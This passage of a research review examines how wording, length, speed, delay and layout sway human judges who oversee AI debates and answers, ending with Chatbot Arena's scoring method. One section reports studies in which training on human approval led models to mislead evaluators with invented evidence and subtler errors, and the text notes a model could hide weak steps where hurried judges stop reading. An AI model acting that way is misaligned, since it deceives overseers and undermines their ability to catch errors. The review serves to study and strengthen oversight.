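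Participants in these experiments didn't have to follow an argument, whereas a debate judge has reasons to consider as well as a feeling of ease. Repetition can also help comprehension, for example by reminding a listener of a definition from twenty minutes earlier, so banning it could do harm. Repetition is riskiest when a debater keeps using a premise without supporting it, because each use makes the premise more familiar without giving the judge a reason to believe it.

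Debate offers some protection against the effect of repetition if both sides repeat their main claims equally often, but less if one debater repeats a single simple claim while the other answers different points each round. In consultancy, only one side's claims become familiar. Asking judges for a probability after each round may not help much, because they rate the final conclusion, and the repeated claim may be a premise they never rated separately.

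The same thing could happen across documents. If ten AI-written safety papers all rest on one unsupported assumption, each would restate it in different words, and by the tenth paper it might feel like background knowledge. A reviewer who already mistook the papers for independent evidence would have a second source of overconfidence.

Researchers could use existing debate transcripts to test whether repetition affects which conclusions judges accept. They could remove every restatement that adds no reason or clarification, give some judges the original transcripts and others the shortened ones, and compare how often each group accepts correct and incorrect conclusions.

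## Experiments on speed, time limits and delay

A judge who reads 240 words a minute needs about 42 minutes to read a 10,000-word debate transcript once. A recording of the same debate, at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, lasts about 67 minutes. Anyone who needs many verdicts therefore has a reason to speed up the recording or limit the judge's time. The table shows how much of the debate a judge would miss with a ten-minute limit.

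| | Words a minute | Time for the whole debate | Words missed after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 240 | 42 minutes | 7,600 |
| Listening at normal speed | 150 | 67 minutes | 8,500 |
| Listening at 1.5 times normal speed | 225 | 44 minutes | 7,750 |
| Listening at twice normal speed | 300 | 33 minutes | 7,000 |

*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) cites a reading speed of 200 to 400 words a minute for college-educated adults who read well. Even at 400 words a minute, a reader given ten minutes for a 10,000-word argument would read 4,000 words and miss the other 6,000. Finishing it would mean skimming at 1,000 words a minute.

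A judge who reads the transcript from the beginning for ten minutes has a 24% chance of reaching a single flaw that is equally likely to be anywhere in it. If the flaw is a contradiction between two passages, each equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of reaching both is about 6%.

### Fast speakers

Much of the early research on speech rate suggested that talking fast helps a speaker. *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) lists studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which listeners thought fast speakers more credible, confident or knowledgeable. But in other studies listeners found them less kind and less dependable, and some experiments found that fast speech was not generally more persuasive. Some of the disagreement may come from the recordings, because researchers often just asked a speaker to talk faster, which can also change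 pitch and volume.

The effect of fast speech may also depend on whether listeners like the message. The blog post *How To Speak Persuasively* (2011) describes an experiment that Stephen Smith and David Shaffer published in 1991, soon after the legal drinking age in the United States rose to 21. Students heard an argument for or against keeping it there. Fast speech made the argument for 21, which students disliked, more persuasive, and the argument against it, which they liked, less persuasive. A plausible explanation is that fast speech left students less time to think of objections to the argument they disliked and of reasons to support the one they liked.

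In 1995 Smith and Shaffer had participants listen to strong or weak arguments at 180 or 220 words a minute, on a topic of moderate or high relevance to them. At the faster speed, the strength of the arguments made less difference to how much people agreed. This happened at both levels of relevance, but the faster speech increased overall agreement only when relevance was moderate.

The first of these results matters more to a judge than the second. Suppose that judges accept 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones at normal speed, and 72% and 48% at a fast speed. With equal numbers of each, they accept 60% of the arguments at either speed, so a study that measured only average persuasion would find no effect. But the share of correct verdicts falls from 70% to 62%, and d′ falls from about 1.1 to about 0.6. A warning might correct a general increase in agreement, but it can't supply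 the reasoning that judges missed because it went by too quickly.

Guyer and colleagues tested a wider range of speeds. In their first experiment, 332 Canadian students heard a woman argue for a scheme that would cut students' fees in exchange for part-time work at the university. The researchers digitally changed the speed of her recording without changing its pitch. Strong arguments persuaded more than weak ones at every speed, but the size of the gap varied. Based on their test statistics, the gap was roughly 0.7 standard deviations at 113 words a minute, 1.7 at 148, 1.3 at 192 and 1.0 at 197. The last two speeds are almost the same, so the difference between their gaps is probably noise.

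A second experiment, on students at a Spanish university, found a smaller gap at 202 words a minute than at 174, but no difference between 174 and 113. It therefore replicated the harm from fast speech but not the harm from slow speech. Across six experiments with 3,958 people, the gap was widest at moderate speeds, though the evidence for this pattern is modest (p = .031). The pooled figures imply that speech 25% faster than average narrows the gap by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with an average gap of about 1 point.

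Speed had a much larger effect on how the speaker came across. In the first experiment, ratings of her confidence rose from 2.95 out of 7 at the slowest speed to 5.89 at 192 words a minute, then fell to 5.39 at the fastest. A judge in an audio debate could therefore mistake a difference in speaking rate for a difference in certainty. This is easy to avoid with synthetic voices, because whoever runs the debate can set both debaters' voices to the same moderate speed.

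These experiments show less about how people judge soundness than the labels "strong" and "weak" suggest. The strong version promised smaller classes and had the support of student groups, while the weak one mentioned a substantial loss of leisure time and had the support of administrators. Students could tell which scheme was more attractive without having to spot an invalid step. If fast speech makes even that difference harder to notice, it probably does the same for subtle errors, but nobody in these experiments had to find one.

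### Recorded lectures at higher speeds

Studies of playback speed use longer recordings and test what people learned from them. Marcus Pearce, a cognitive scientist, describes a meta-analysis of 24 such studies in an article on ScienceAlert. Students watched a lecture at normal speed or at 1.25 to 2.5 times that speed, then took the same test. Speeds up to 1.5 times normal lowered scores very little. If students average 75% with a standard deviation of 20 points, watching at 1.5 times normal speed would lower the average by 2 points, and 2.5 times would lower it by 17. One of the studies found that fast playback lowered scores more for people aged 61 to 94 than for younger adults.

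A later, smaller meta-analysis had more negative results. Huang, Du and Yang (2025), in *Facilitating or hindering learning*, combined 12 papers and found that faster playback lowered students' scores on tests of memory (g = −0.41) and on tests of applying what they had learned to new problems (g = −0.50). The second kind of test is closer to a judge's work. But these averages mix small and large increases in speed, and Huang and colleagues warn that publication bias may have exaggerated the effects.

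The review also describes at least one of its included studies inconsistently. Its text says the study found no significant effect of speed on comprehension, but its data table lists effects of −1.62 and −1.17. With nearly 50 students in each comparison, effects that large would very likely be significant. Either the description or the numbers must be wrong, and if the numbers are wrong, the review's average for memory is too negative.

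Individual experiments disagree as well. Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in double time*, found that performance suffered little at up to twice normal speed but declined beyond that. Chen, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions on the Comprehension of Audio*, found that even 2.5 times normal speed did not impair test performance. The difficulty of the material probably explains some of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which playing a video at 1.5 times normal speed lowered memory scores when the content was hard but not when it was easy. Listeners also differ in how well they cope with fast video, which *When fast becomes too fast* (2026), an eye-tracking study of 38 people, links to working memory.

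Judges who listen to a debate at 1.5 times normal speed seem likely to understand what the debaters said, but they might do a worse job of weighing the arguments. That speed raises 150 words a minute to 225, slightly faster than the fastest recording Guyer and colleagues used, and their listeners were already responding less to the quality of the arguments at around 200. Researchers could check this by playing judges the same sound and unsound arguments at several speeds, then testing their comprehension and asking for a verdict.

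Judges could also use the time they save to listen again. Two passes through a 10,000-word debate at double speed take 67 minutes, the same as one pass at normal speed. Murphy and colleagues found no general advantage in watching a lecture twice at double speed rather than once at normal speed. The second viewing did help when it came immediately before the test, perhaps only because students had less time to forget. A judge might get more out of a second pass than a student would, because by then the judge knows which claims the conclusion depends on. But both passes would run at 300 words a minute, and comprehension starts to decline at about 275, according to Alan Castel, a co-author of the study, in *How much do students learn when they double the speed* (2022).

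### Losing sight of earlier text

Geipel and Keysar's readers scored about 7 percentage points lower when earlier phrases disappeared from view, but riddles are short and leave little to reread. The loss should be greater in a long transcript, at least where the judge has to compare passages that are far apart. To test this, researchers could show a debate one paragraph at a time, give only half the judges a back button, and plant some contradictions in neighbouring paragraphs and others thousands of words apart. If the transience account is right, the button should help most with the distant contradictions. It would also be worth recording how often judges press it.

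Chatbots usually display their answers a few words at a time. The earlier words stay on the screen, but the display speed can still matter while the text is arriving. Zhou and colleagues describe an early experiment on computer terminals by Tombaugh and colleagues, in which people understood text better when it appeared at 30 characters a second than at 15 or 960. By their conversion, 30 characters a second is about 300 words a minute, in the middle of the normal range for good readers. The slowest speed was therefore about 150 words a minute, the rate of ordinary speech, and the fastest was close to showing the whole text at once.

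People understood less when the text appeared almost at once, which is a little surprising because they could then read at their own speed. Perhaps a steady stream discourages skimming. That would be useful for interface designers to know, but one old experiment is limited evidence. A 10,000-word argument streamed at 300 words a minute would also take 33 minutes to appear, and many judges would presumably look away and come back when it had finished.

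### Streaming and delay as cues

How fast a chatbot's text appears also affects what people think of it. Zhou and colleagues asked 297 people to imagine writing a story or a business document with an AI tool. The AI's contributions were fixed in advance and randomly assigned to appear at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute. In two further conditions, the letters appeared backwards or in random order, which people disliked and trusted less. People rated the text's quality highest at 600 words a minute, although the researchers had expected speed to make no difference to these ratings.

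The effect was small, and participants rated short passages of ordinary prose rather than arguments. In their comments, some described slow text as more detailed and fast text as lacking depth, although speed was unrelated to content. One participant said the slow version gives an illusion of greater computing power, and so of greater accuracy.

A longer wait before an answer can also make it seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 Americans did three short tasks with GPT-4o, such as improving an email or weighing up a job offer. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). The difference between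 the 2-second and 9-second groups is about 0.3 standard deviations. The 9-second group also rated the answers more useful than the 2-second group did, but ratings of trust did not differ reliably.

The delay was artificial and the same model wrote all the answers, so the wait was unrelated to their quality. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, while 14% suspected a technical problem. Interpreting a delay as thinking is understandable, because some real systems do take longer when they reason more. In a live debate, however, a debater could seem more thoughtful just because its server was slow. Releasing both debaters' turns after the same delay would prevent this with almost no downside.

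A pause could also help judges if they use it to think. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-framed delays made people better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and less likely to over-rely on AI. In their own study, only five participants, all in the 9-second group, mentioned using the wait productively, such as by planning their next question or rereading the instructions. Watching a blinking cursor for 20 seconds is also very different from being asked to write down an answer during a delay.

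### Judging AI advice against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it helps to make people answer before they see the AI's advice. Participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended a medicine and gave a short explanation, either before the participant decided or after they had made an initial choice. The recommendation was sometimes wrong.

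In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some of them hurried by timers. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first were quicker than the others and accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Swaroop and colleagues did not find this pattern among people who were not under time pressure. They suggest that the advice acts as an anchor, a starting point that people adjust by thinking further, and that people in a hurry stop adjusting too soon. They also cite a study in which giving people more time made them less likely to follow the AI against their own knowledge.

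An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Once participants had worked under time pressure, they kept behaving in much the same way when the timers were off. If judges of AI arguments respond similarly, a judge who spends the morning making quick verdicts may not slow down for an important one in the afternoon.

Asking for a decision first may also lead people to pay too little attention to correct advice, because they have already worked out an answer. And judges of long arguments often have no answer of their own to give, whereas anyone could solve the alien puzzles with enough care.

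Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a task much closer to oversight. They gave 393 people a set of documents that differed in relevance, trustworthiness and point of view, and asked them to write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

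With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began on their own. With 30 minutes, those who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved their work but did little for those who began with the chatbot. People rated their own critical thinking about the same in each group, so they probably couldn't have told which arrangement worked better for them.

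The essay scores reflect the number and quality of the arguments people drew from the documents, not whether their final decision was right. The chatbot was also meant to help people, not persuade them to take a side. Still, the result suggests that more time may not always mean more scrutiny. A judge who has 42 minutes to read a debate transcript and starts with an AI summary may benefit little from the last 30 minutes.

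### More time for each argument, or more verdicts

An organisation with a fixed number of paid hours has to choose between a few careful verdicts and many quick ones. UK AISI lists limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. The right balance is not yet known. It depends on how quickly accuracy improves with more time per verdict and on whether hurried judges all make the same mistakes.

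Suppose a judge who spends 42 minutes reading a whole 10,000-word transcript gives the right verdict 75% of the time. For the same paid time, five judges could each spend a little over eight minutes on it and then vote. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 68% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, and about 76% of the time when each is right 65% of the time. A five-point difference in the hurried judges' accuracy is therefore enough to change whether the vote or the single reader is better, and nobody can guess that accuracy closely enough in advance.

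The judges' errors are unlikely to be independent. At 240 words a minute, all five would read only roughly the first 2,000 words. If the decisive flaw is at word 8,000, none of them will reach it, and adding more judges won't help. Giving each judge a different fifth of the transcript would cover all of it, but no judge would see both passages when one fifth contradicts another. An opponent in a debate could quote the two passages together, but the judge would need time to check that the quotations are fair.

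How the verdicts will be used also matters. When developers train a model on thousands of judgments, random mistakes partly cancel out, so many quick verdicts may be good value. But mistakes that hurried judges share remain, and the model would learn to exploit them, for example by putting its weakest steps where people have stopped reading. The case for paying someone to read to the end is much stronger when a decision to release a system depends on a single safety argument.

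Researchers could narrow the question with transcripts whose correct answers they know. They could give different judges 10, 20, 40 or 80 minutes with the same transcript, record how much each judge read, and measure how often two judges with the same time limit make the same mistake. Plotting accuracy against time would show how much an extra minute helps, and the rate of shared mistakes would show how much of that improvement could come from adding judges instead.

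## Experiments on the wording, length and layout of AI-written answers

Most of the experiments so far used material that people wrote. Other researchers have shown people AI-written answers and varied their wording, length or layout. These answers are closer to what an overseer reads, but most are short, and changing their wording or length usually changes their content too.

### Detail and tone

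*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 American participants. They rated each claim from 0 to 100, read a short AI response to it, and rated it again. Some claims were factual, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and others were matters of opinion.

The responses were either brief, with one citation and one key fact, or detailed, with at least two of each plus statistics. Each was also written in a hedged ("might"), neutral, or emphatic ("undoubtedly") tone. The researchers call the neutral tone "medium confidence", but these responses contained plain statements, without hedges or claims of certainty.

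Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 15.6 points after neutral responses, 13.2 after emphatic ones and 10.6 after hedged ones. Extra detail added about 3.7 points. People were also more likely to switch sides after detailed or neutral responses, but no more likely to do so after emphatic responses than after hedged ones. A debater trained to win might well learn to write plain, detailed prose, which a rule against boastful language wouldn't prevent.

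This experiment can't show whether tone or detail affects how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because the AI was right about every factual claim. Participants' accuracy on these claims rose from 63% to 80% after they read the responses, and anything that made the AI more convincing would have improved their accuracy. Participants also misidentified which side the AI was on in about 10% of cases, even though the responses were short. A judge of a long debate could make the same mistake about a single step, and asking the judge to restate each side's position would be an easy way to check.

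In an older study, Tom Hosking and colleagues (2023) reported that human raters approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The two results are compatible, because emphatic wording may persuade people less than plain wording and still hide errors better than hedged wording.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

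In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read AI answers to exam-style or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models had answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, and most participants didn't know enough about the subjects to check the answers.

In one experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were most confident in the AI's answer after a long explanation, less confident after a short one, and least confident after the bare sentence.

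The long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by the AUC, which is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare sentences, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these averages are equivalent to d′ values of about 0.14 and 0.25.

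Both figures are low partly because the researchers also varied how sure each explanation sounded, regardless of the model's confidence, so the tone did not help people judge whether an answer was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

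Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgments in which low-confidence answers had uncertain wording and high-confidence answers had confident wording. Calibration and discrimination both improved. However, people did not choose better answers of their own, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which one is right. An overseer could still benefit by sending doubtful answers to an expert, as long as nobody trains the model to sound confident.

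Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether explanations make people more confident. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the extra confidence may have come from practice.

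*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment with roughly 200 people in which explanations made no difference to confidence. Average confidence was 5.7 to 5.8 out of 7 whether people received an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. Confidence was already near the top of the scale without an explanation, so explanations had little room to raise it. People were also nearly as confident when the AI's advice was wrong as when it was right. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) likewise reports that people who checked claims with AI explanations or retrieved passages had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their verdicts were wrong.

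### Fewer words with the facts left in

If length itself persuaded people, shorter replies should persuade them less. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* with people who believed in a conspiracy theory. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans described their theory, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, talked to an AI model that argued against the theory, and then rated their belief again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

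| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| AI informs but does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers reveal that the AI will try to persuade | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

The instruction to be brief cut the AI's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588, with no detectable loss of persuasion. Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied much more on stories and metaphors.

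This is good evidence that facts matter more than length, but it doesn't show that length has no effect. The short replies had half as many words as the standard version but only about a third fewer factual claims (about 18 per conversation, compared with 26), so the number of claims per thousand words rose from about 21 to 30. The experiment could also have missed a small difference. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard version's effect, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

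The result is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, in which an AI model lost its lead over human debaters after limits on length and speed cut its claims by about two-thirds. It also fits the results of Steyvers and colleagues, in whose study the shortest answers gave no reasons. Perhaps people believe an answer more when it seems to give more reasons, and extra words matter mainly because they usually add reasons.

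In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single tailored message, which had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to about 100%). This makes it more likely that results from conversations also apply to an overseer who only reads a document.

In both experiments, the AI argued against conspiracy theories, presumably with mostly sound arguments, so the experiments can't show whether people respond to facts or to anything that looks like a fact. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. A word limit on debaters might not solve that problem, since a short reply can contain as many false claims as true ones.

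Costello and colleagues found no detectable effect of revealing the AI's persuasive aim. By contrast, de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, found that disclosing an AI's involvement made listeners more resistant. They played recordings of debates involving AI models to three groups of five people. The group that didn't know an AI was involved reported changing position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for the two groups that knew. With only 15 listeners, this is weak evidence. Costello and colleagues' participants all knew they were talking to an AI, as judges in an oversight protocol would.

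### The best length when people listen

An explanation that is the right length on a screen may be too long when spoken. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a system that answered factual questions from Wikipedia. The 75 participants in each condition accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong. They gained 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

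The evidence for each answer was either one sentence from Wikipedia or the whole passage around it, and people either read it or heard a synthetic voice read it. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Evidence | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence (about 15 seconds when spoken) | 74.7% | 75.6% |
| Whole passage (30 to 40 seconds) | 77.6% | 70.4% |

The medium made almost no difference for a single sentence, but readers of the whole passage did about seven percentage points better than listeners (p < .01). This is unusually direct evidence on how presentation affects judges, because the words were the same in both media and the researchers scored verdicts rather than beliefs. The result also fits the transience account.

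The gap seems surprisingly large for such short passages. Voice quality probably doesn't explain it, since more than 90% of listeners rated the voice as good or excellent. About 65% of listeners thought the passage was too long, while over 85% of readers thought it was the right length. If listeners struggle after 40 seconds, they could struggle much more in a half-hour debate. However, these paid online workers had less reason to concentrate than a professional overseer would.

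The researchers also wrote one-sentence summaries that packed in information from the whole passage. Listeners who heard these gave correct verdicts only 71.3% of the time, so a shorter spoken explanation isn't always better. Dense sentences seem to be hard to follow by ear, and compressing a debate transcript for audio might therefore not help much.

González and colleagues attribute 60% to 65% of participants' errors to plausible explanations whose evidence sounded relevant but didn't answer the question. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and cited a passage that accurately identified him as a Portuguese friar but did not mention adoption. A long AI-generated argument could likewise contain many true statements that don't support its conclusion.

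### Displays of a model's reasoning

People miss gaps between evidence and conclusion, so showing them how the steps of an argument connect might help. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 125 undergraduates. Each student checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, each four to seven steps long, and tried to find the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong. There was no time limit.

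The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four displays. The first was plain text. The second divided the text into highlighted steps that appeared one at a time. The third showed the reasoning as simple computer code, and the fourth showed it as a graph, with arrows from each quantity to the results that depended on it.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
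|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Readers gave more accurate verdicts and were better at finding the faulty step with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text. The differences in time were not reliable, but the improvement did not come from readers spending longer.

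The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of how well students told correct solutions from wrong ones, because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the four groups. The rate of finding the faulty step is more convincing, since students couldn't find it just by marking every solution wrong. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the displays lead people to reject sound reasoning.

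The interactive displays also shared several features that the plain text lacked, including a summary of the problem beside the solution and a separate colour for each quantity. These aids may explain much of the improvement, and the differences between the three interactive displays were not reliable. There is therefore a good case for some kind of structured display, but not yet for graphs in particular.

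Highlighting can also do harm. *HoT* (2025) describes a way to make a model highlight the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. In a test with 63 students, half the answers were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same text without them. Everyone had up to two minutes for each answer.

The students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for those without. They accepted 84% of the right answers, compared with 79%, but caught only 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 72%. From these rates, d′ falls from about 1.39 without highlights to 1.14 with them, and the criterion moves from −0.11 to −0.45, so highlights mostly made people more willing to accept an answer. If the two groups were about the same size, the drop in errors caught is about 2.6 standard errors, and the gain on right answers is less than one.

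*HoT* points out that models are usually right, so highlights could still raise overall accuracy. On these figures, they would do so if more than about 75% of answers were right. If 90% were right, judges would give correct verdicts about 82% of the time with highlights and 78% without. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be correct 90% of the time. Judges are needed to catch the other 10%, and they would accept 45% of those wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without.

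The displays in the two experiments emphasised different things. A graph shows where each number comes from, so a wrong connection is visible. Highlights show that an answer mentions facts from the question, which can make it look well supported even if the reasoning between those facts is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing the two displays on the same set of right and wrong answers.

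Some newer tools let people inspect the evidence behind an answer. *HANSEL* (2026) tested one for web agents, which are AI systems that look things up and carry out tasks on websites. When the agent was right, people submitted the correct answer in 96.4% of trials with the tool and 89.3% without it. When the agent was wrong, the figures were 67.9% with the tool and 60.7% without it. Unlike the highlights, the tool seems to have helped in both cases. However, all four percentages are rounded multiples of 1/28, so each improvement may amount to as few as two trials.

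*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool that combines automatic error detection with diagrams of a model's reasoning. The paper evaluates the tool through a technical test of the error detector, two case studies and interviews with 16 people. Interviews can show whether people find the tool useful, but a controlled comparison would be needed to show whether it helps them catch more errors.

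Long arguments would be harder to display as a graph than school arithmetic problems, which divide into a few steps that are each right or wrong. A safety assessment may contain hundreds of claims that support each other to different degrees, and someone has to decide which connections to draw. If the AI system that wrote the argument also draws the graph, it may leave out an assumption that the conclusion depends on. A separate system could draw the graph, or a debate opponent could add missing assumptions, but the judge would then have to decide whose graph to trust.

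### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In the experiments above, researchers chose how to present an answer. Training a model on human approval can also change the presentation unintentionally. In 2024, Wen and colleagues studied this by comparing people's judgments of models before and after such training.

Wen and colleagues trained a model on two tasks. In the first, it answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (about 3,750 words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote short programs. Developers can't ask a person to rate every output during training, so they usually train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts human ratings. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes by users of a public chatbot site. For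 the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks that human evaluators made.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program. The table shows how training changed their verdicts.

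| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators also kept up their effort. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after it. But a person reading at an ordinary speed covers only about 720 words in three minutes, a fifth of the passage, so evaluators often had to rely on the model's account of it.

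After training, the models argued for wrong answers more consistently, with more convincing invented evidence and subtler errors of reasoning. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. The programs the models wrote became harder to read after training, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the wrong programs often passed. Clear, coherent prose and hard-to-follow code can therefore both hide errors, which is a problem for any safeguard that treats either fluency or difficulty as the warning sign.

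Later work has cast doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's training code cut the passages to about 480 tokens, so the model couldn't have worked out the right answer to roughly 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

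Chandna and colleagues reran the training that used chatbot votes, with a newer model and the full passages. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but restored the shortened passages, accuracy hardly improved, so most of the gain came from giving the models the full text. They did not rerun the other two kinds of training or repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has that effect.

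The critique does not invalidate the measurements of human judgment. Whatever went wrong in the code, hurried evaluators accepted far more wrong answers after the models were trained. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on true correctness misled people much less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that rewarding models for seeming right caused the increase.

The flawed set-up may still be a useful model of some situations that overseers face. A reward model that can't see the passage is much like a person who rates a safety argument without being able to check its evidence. In both cases, training can reward how convincing an argument is but not whether it is true. The comparison is imperfect because a capable AI system would often know the right answer, while the model in this experiment usually had no way to find it. If true arguments are easier to make convincing,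 a system that knows the answer could earn approval by being right. Researchers could test this by giving a model all the evidence, training it with raters who have only part of it, and measuring how often new judges accept its wrong answers.

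## Voting records from deployed chatbots

Wen and colleagues trained some of their models with a reward model trained on votes from a public chatbot site, where people compare two AI answers and pick the one they prefer. Such sites have collected millions of votes from people asking their own questions. The votes are good evidence of which answers people like, but nobody records which answer was correct, so votes alone can't show whether length or formatting makes people choose wrong answers more often.

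### From votes to scores

The research organisation LMSYS opened the site Chatbot Arena in 2023, and the site later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two anonymous models, side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed nearly 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

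Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. Each AI model has a strength, β. When a vote has a winner, the chance that A beats B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β_A − β_B)])

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. Arena estimates the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, so a win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one. It then scales the scores so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the higher-scoring model wins. Only the gaps between scores have meaning. In its analysis of votes from April to July 2025, for example, LMArena (2025) fixed one older model at 1,114 points and scored the others relative to it.

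The gaps at the top of the table are small. In November 2026 the first two models had 1,527 and 1,520 points, so the formula predicts that the leader would win 51% of decisive votes between them. It would win 55% against the fifteenth-place model, which had 1,493 points. A modest preference for one style of answer could therefore change the order.

### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced a correction called style control, prompted by the question of why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The correction extends the ranking formula with four differences between the two answers: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

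P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)])

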